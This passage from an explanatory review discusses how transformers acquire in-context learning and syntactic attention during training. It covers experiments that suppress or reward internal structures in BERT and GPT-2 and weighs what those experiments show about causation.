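which is 79% with 8 classes and 56% with 32. Networks restricted to this circuit came very close to the predicted values. This also explains why the ordinary networks skipped the second stage when there were 128 or more classes, since elimination would hardly ever have helped.

Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether the early circuits are necessary. Before training began, they removed every attention pattern except those of the third circuit, and the network reached 100% accuracy without stopping at the earlier plateaus. So the early circuits are not needed once the right attention patterns are available. But the experiment supplied those patterns and removed their competitors at the same time, so it can't show whether the early circuits normally delay the third one. A better test would block only the early circuits and let the network learn the third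 by itself.

Changing the data altered the stages too. With 16 or more examples in the context, the network reached perfect accuracy in a single rise. Increasing the number of tasks from 3 to 18 lowered the first plateau and lengthened the time before the next jump.

Adding heads made the accuracy curve smooth, but the circuits still changed. In a network with two heads per layer, one head continued to work without using the context while the other developed the final circuit. Around step 30,000, the second head's attention resembled the intermediate circuit, though accuracy showed no separate stage. A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that the circuits stayed the same, because one head can keep performance steady while another changes.

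### When an early strategy helps

An early strategy hastens the jump if it trains a component that the later mechanism needs and that would otherwise receive little training. It delays the jump if it trains a component in the wrong direction or removes the error that would have driven learning of the later mechanism, as memorisation does in Nguyen and Reddy's theory. A competing strategy may also affect when BERT learns syntax.

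An early strategy can both hasten the jump, by training a part it needs, and delay it, by removing some of the error that drives learning. In the product model, having one of three parts ready cut the wait to about a quarter of its length, so an early strategy that trained one part would have to remove about three quarters of the driving error to cancel the benefit. If it removes nearly all the error, the jump may never come. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that the variety of distances between trigger tokens in the training data influences whether transformers learn a shortcut or an induction head. If the distance never changed, for example, a head could copy from a fixed position.

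For a new task, the accounts predict different effects of removing an early strategy:

| Account | What the early strategy does | Effect of removing it | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | trains the output to recognise labels | later or less reliable jump | supplying copying should cancel the effect |
| Singh and colleagues | trains a shared second layer | later jump | supplying a partly trained second layer should cancel the effect |
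| Edelman and colleagues | draws the first layer to the current token | earlier jump | supplying previous-token attention should cancel the effect |
| Nguyen and Reddy | removes error | earlier jump | the shift should grow with the share of error removed |

One experiment could test Reddy's account against that of Edelman and colleagues. Each training sequence would come from a new Markov chain with eight equally common states. In one version, each chain's eight states would be drawn at random from 32, and in the other, every chain would use the same eight. Only in the first version could a network improve its predictions by noticing which states appear in the context.

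Reddy's account predicts that this would train the output and make the jump more reliable. The theory of Edelman and colleagues suggests that it would draw the first layer towards the current token and delay the jump. Both effects might occur and partly cancel out. Repeating the two versions with perfect copying, and then with perfect previous-token attention, would show the size of each effect.

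## What happens when training discourages or rewards an internal structure?

Researchers can also change the loss, without changing the network or its data, so that training discourages or rewards a particular internal structure. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a transformer trained on books and Wikipedia. They moved, enlarged and eliminated an abrupt increase in attention between grammatically related words, and tested how this affected the model's grasp of grammar.

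### Attention that follows grammar

BERT learns by masked language modelling. Training hides 15% of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides of it. Each position can therefore attend to both earlier and later words.

In the phrase "builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". Linguists call "nests" the parent of "ugly", and "builds" the parent of "nests". In a trained BERT, some attention heads attend mostly between adjectives and their nouns, and others between verbs and their objects. Chen and colleagues call this *syntactic attention structure*.

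Chen and colleagues score the structure by using attention to predict the parse, the diagram of which word depends on which. For each head, a word's predicted parent is the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. They pick the most accurate head for each type of grammatical relation. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is how often these heads' predictions are correct across all relations.

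Chen and colleagues tested grammar separately with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BERT doesn't predict sentences from left to right, so they scored each sentence by masking each token in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens. UAS depends only on attention and BLiMP only on predictions, so their definitions don't force them to rise together.

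### Two jumps in an ordinary run

The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in all three runs, each with a different random seed. UAS jumped at the start of the drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began its own rapid rise a little later, while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues date each jump to the step $t$ where the curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply, which is where

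$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

is largest.

Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the average attention weight on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the acceptable sentence, so neither is just an effect of thresholding in the metric. Both also remained when the researchers measured training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps, so a burst of unusually large updates doesn't explain them.

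The structure also appears sharply as the amount of data grows. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and measured each model at its best checkpoint. UAS rose steeply over a certain range of sizes. In a simplified attention model they solved mathematically, heads specialise only above a critical amount of data. In an ordinary run, the model sees more data as training goes on, so the structure may appear late partly because the earlier data were not enough to determine it.

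### A penalty on attention

Chen and colleagues added a term to the usual masked-language-modelling loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \max_{h}\,\alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_{h}\,\alpha^{h}_{ji}.$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words whose parent is word $i$, and $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$. Each maximum runs over all heads in all layers, so the penalty still applies if the pattern moves to another head.

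Training minimises $L$. If $\lambda$ is positive, attention between related words raises the loss, so training discourages it, whereas a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. Setting $\lambda$ to zero restores ordinary training. The suppression experiments used $\lambda = 0.001$. Even at this small value, if a text contained 400 related pairs with $\gamma = 1$, the penalty would add 0.4 to a loss that is normally below 2.

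The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The loss excludes the penalty. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the models were trained further.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

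With suppression throughout, neither UAS nor BLiMP showed a clear jump. Some jumps that seemed to be missing in grokking were only late. That is less likely here, because after 300,000 steps, about ten times as long as an ordinary model needs, the suppressed models averaged 0.62 on BLiMP, compared with 0.75 for ordinary models.

### Brief and prolonged suppression

Chen and colleagues also suppressed the structure for different lengths of time, then removed the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to zero. Brief suppression made the jump in UAS earlier and larger. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump, and if suppression lasted long enough, the jump never happened.

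The turning point was close to 6,000 steps, when the permanently suppressed models had their own early drop in loss. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. Around this time, the suppressed models became better at predicting a hidden word from a long stretch of surrounding text, and only later from a short one. The attention a word received also depended less on its distance. Chen and colleagues therefore think the alternative strategy uses the meaning of distant words instead of local syntax.

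Removing the penalty during this early drop produced worse models on every measure than removing it earlier or later. A model that had already gone through the early drop never made the usual jump in syntactic attention.

Brief suppression made the jump come earlier, which should not have happened if the penalty only slowed learning. The amount of data also can't set the timing by itself, because the briefly suppressed models made the jump after seeing less text than the ordinary ones.

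The alternative strategy may not compete with syntactic attention in the way that early strategies compete with later ones in the in-context learning (ICL) tasks. The penalty pushes attention away from related words, which are often close together, so it may have created much of the preference for distant text.

The benefit of brief suppression was also small and temporary. Chen and colleagues chose to suppress for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, which biases the comparison at that point in favour of suppression. By 300,000 steps, the briefly suppressed and ordinary models both had a loss of 1.55, but their predictions still differed more than those of two ordinary runs usually do.

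### Does grammar depend on the structure?

The suppressed models had a higher loss than the ordinary ones, so they might have done badly on grammar because they were worse language models overall. The rewarded models are good evidence against this, because they did as well on BLiMP as the ordinary models even though they had a far higher loss than the suppressed models and the lowest GLUE score. Suppression therefore seems to harm grammar in particular.

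The timing of the jumps also supports a link. Chen and colleagues report that the jump in BLiMP always followed the jump in UAS, even when they changed when the UAS jump occurred. This is more informative than the order of the jumps in ordinary runs, where any two abilities might appear in sequence by coincidence.

However, the penalty changes the training objective from the first step and affects more than syntax. An adjective is usually next to its noun, so discouraging attention between them also discourages attention to neighbouring words in general. A model that uses neighbouring words less would probably make more grammatical mistakes even if its heads had never specialised in syntax.

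Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might affect some other factor, but argue that it targets syntax closely, so whatever it changes should at least be strongly associated with syntactic attention. This addresses the concern that UAS is an imperfect measure of syntax. It doesn't address the concern that the penalty also reduces attention between neighbouring words, which is useful for much besides grammar. A matched control would penalise attention between syntactically unrelated words that are the same distance apart. If BLiMP scores fell just as far, the loss of syntactic attention would not explain the original result.

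Rewarding the structure didn't improve final grammatical accuracy, but this doesn't rule out a causal link, because the structure could be necessary only up to a point. In the rewarded models, BLiMP accuracy jumped before UAS had finished rising, and Chen and colleagues suggest that UAS only has to reach some threshold. Sabry and Belz found that more active induction heads didn't consistently improve ICL either, and they distinguish between making a mechanism visible and making the network rely on it.

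A threshold could also explain the most awkward result. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either loss or BLiMP accuracy. For example, if grammar required a UAS of 30% and all 25 models scored above 40%, the differences in UAS between them wouldn't matter. The $R^2$ values they report, −2,821 for loss and −317 for BLiMP, can't be used to judge how weak the relation is, because an ordinary line of best fit can't have a negative $R^2$ on the data used to fit it.

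Calling the structure "necessary" for grammar is too strong if it means all grammar. Models trained with the structure suppressed scored 17 percentage points above chance on BLiMP, compared with 24 for ordinary models, so they had about 70% of the ordinary models' measured ability. Chen and colleagues accept that the model learns other ways to represent some of what the structure normally provides.

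### Why test during learning?

Chen and colleagues argue that experiments on finished models can't settle whether a structure matters. Observing a structure doesn't show that it does anything, since it may be a side effect of training. Biologists call similar by-products of evolution spandrels, and the human chin may be one.

Deleting the structure from a finished model is better evidence, but it can mislead too, because other parts of the network may have adapted to the structure, so that removing it causes damage even if it is no longer useful. If training discourages the structure from the start, the other parts never come to depend on it, and the network has time to find an alternative. A lasting loss of ability is then harder to explain as a side effect of sudden deletion.

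Deletion also tests only the finished network. A structure could be essential for learning an ability and have no role in it afterwards.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a case of this kind in networks that classify photographs. They measured how strongly each neuron favours one class, such as a particular breed of dog, with the index

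$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for the others. A neuron with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8.

In the early and middle layers, this selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity from different points in training. A penalty from the beginning clearly reduced accuracy, but one that started after five epochs hardly did. Selective neurons in the finished network therefore seem to be remnants of a structure that was useful early on, though the researchers don't know how it helped.

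An earlier study by Leavitt and Morcos found that networks could do without much of this selectivity, and sometimes did better without it. They usually kept the penalty constant throughout training, so their results don't fit easily with Ranadive and colleagues' finding that suppressing selectivity early in training does harm. Leavitt and Morcos used a smaller network and an easier set of images, which may explain the difference.

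BERT responded differently to early suppression, which did no lasting harm if it ended within 3,000 steps. But Chen and colleagues always applied the penalty from the start, so they can't tell whether BERT needs syntactic attention only to acquire grammar or also to use it. Starting the penalty at 50,000 steps, well after both jumps, would distinguish these possibilities. If BLiMP accuracy stayed high as UAS fell, BERT would no longer need the structure by then.

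### A penalised pattern can move elsewhere

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, later applied the syntactic penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict the next token. Without the penalty, UAS jumped between 16 and 64 million tokens. With $\lambda = 0.001$ it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it hardly rose at all. After the point where UAS normally jumps, the unpenalised model had the highest BLiMP accuracy and the most heavily penalised model had the lowest.

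This graded response is better evidence than a single comparison, though three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. A stronger penalty also does more to discourage attention to neighbouring words, so the objection to the BERT experiment applies here too.

Aoyama and Wilcox also penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, using random sequences that repeat. The pattern almost disappeared and the ICL score fell. They mainly wanted to explain why language models predict human reading times less well after the transition. Both penalties reduced this decline in some cases, but often not completely, and they concede that they may not have fully suppressed the transition.

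*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* applied the same kind of penalty to repeated random sequences, and the model learned to avoid the pattern there while still using it on ordinary text. The same may have happened in Aoyama and Wilcox's experiment. They measured the pattern only on random sequences, so the drop in their ICL score is better evidence than that measurement that their penalty also affected ordinary text.

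Penalising the pattern on the training text itself weakened it everywhere, but the model could still copy. The model learned to read the token it needed from a neighbouring position instead, where earlier heads can copy information about that token.

The researchers also reset the weights of any head that developed a strong induction pattern. The network then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

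These failures matter for BERT because UAS measures the same attention pattern that Chen and colleagues penalised. A UAS near zero shows that syntactically related words no longer attend strongly to each other, but information about a word's parent might still reach it through a third word. The suppressed models may therefore have kept some syntactic processing, which could be why they still handled much of grammar correctly.

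### Removing the reason to form the structure

The same researchers had more success when they removed the incentive to copy. They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text but left out the loss on every token that an induction head could predict. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly developed a very strong induction pattern. In the altered model, only one head developed such a pattern, over about 1,800 steps, and the usual jump in the ICL score disappeared.

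This experiment included a matched control, which the syntactic penalty experiment lacks. Another model was trained without the loss on the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the altered one. Having fewer tokens to learn from therefore doesn't explain why the altered model copied so poorly.

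Other kinds of ICL still appeared at about the usual time. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", for example, a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the context. On 34 tasks of this general type, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

The jump in the ICL score therefore seems to depend on learning to copy, but a model can infer a task from examples without that jump. It may still need induction heads for such tasks, since one strong head remained. The main comparison used one seed, though two further seeds gave similar results.

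Changing the weight of individual tokens in the loss can also shift the timing of the transition. The paper cites Wang and Murfet (2026), who used this method to hasten, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter language model.

### Has the BERT experiment confirmed the link?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Position* (June 2026) that a science of AI has to explain how models develop, not only describe finished ones. They use the BERT experiment as an example of how to do this. In their reading, Chen and colleagues changed when the syntactic structure formed and so confirmed that it caused the later jump in grammatical ability. Naomi Saphra worked on both the position paper and the BERT experiment.

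The experiment shows that changing attention between related words changes when, and how well, BERT learns grammar, which the correlation across seeds could not show. But "brought about" suggests that the syntactic pattern itself was the cause, and the experiment can't establish that without a control for attention to neighbouring words.

Biderman and colleagues also describe class-selective neurons as a "vestigial remnant" of early training, and as a warning against trusting structures that are easy to interpret. This description fits the finished networks well, but it leaves out that suppressing the same neurons from the start of training made the networks worse.
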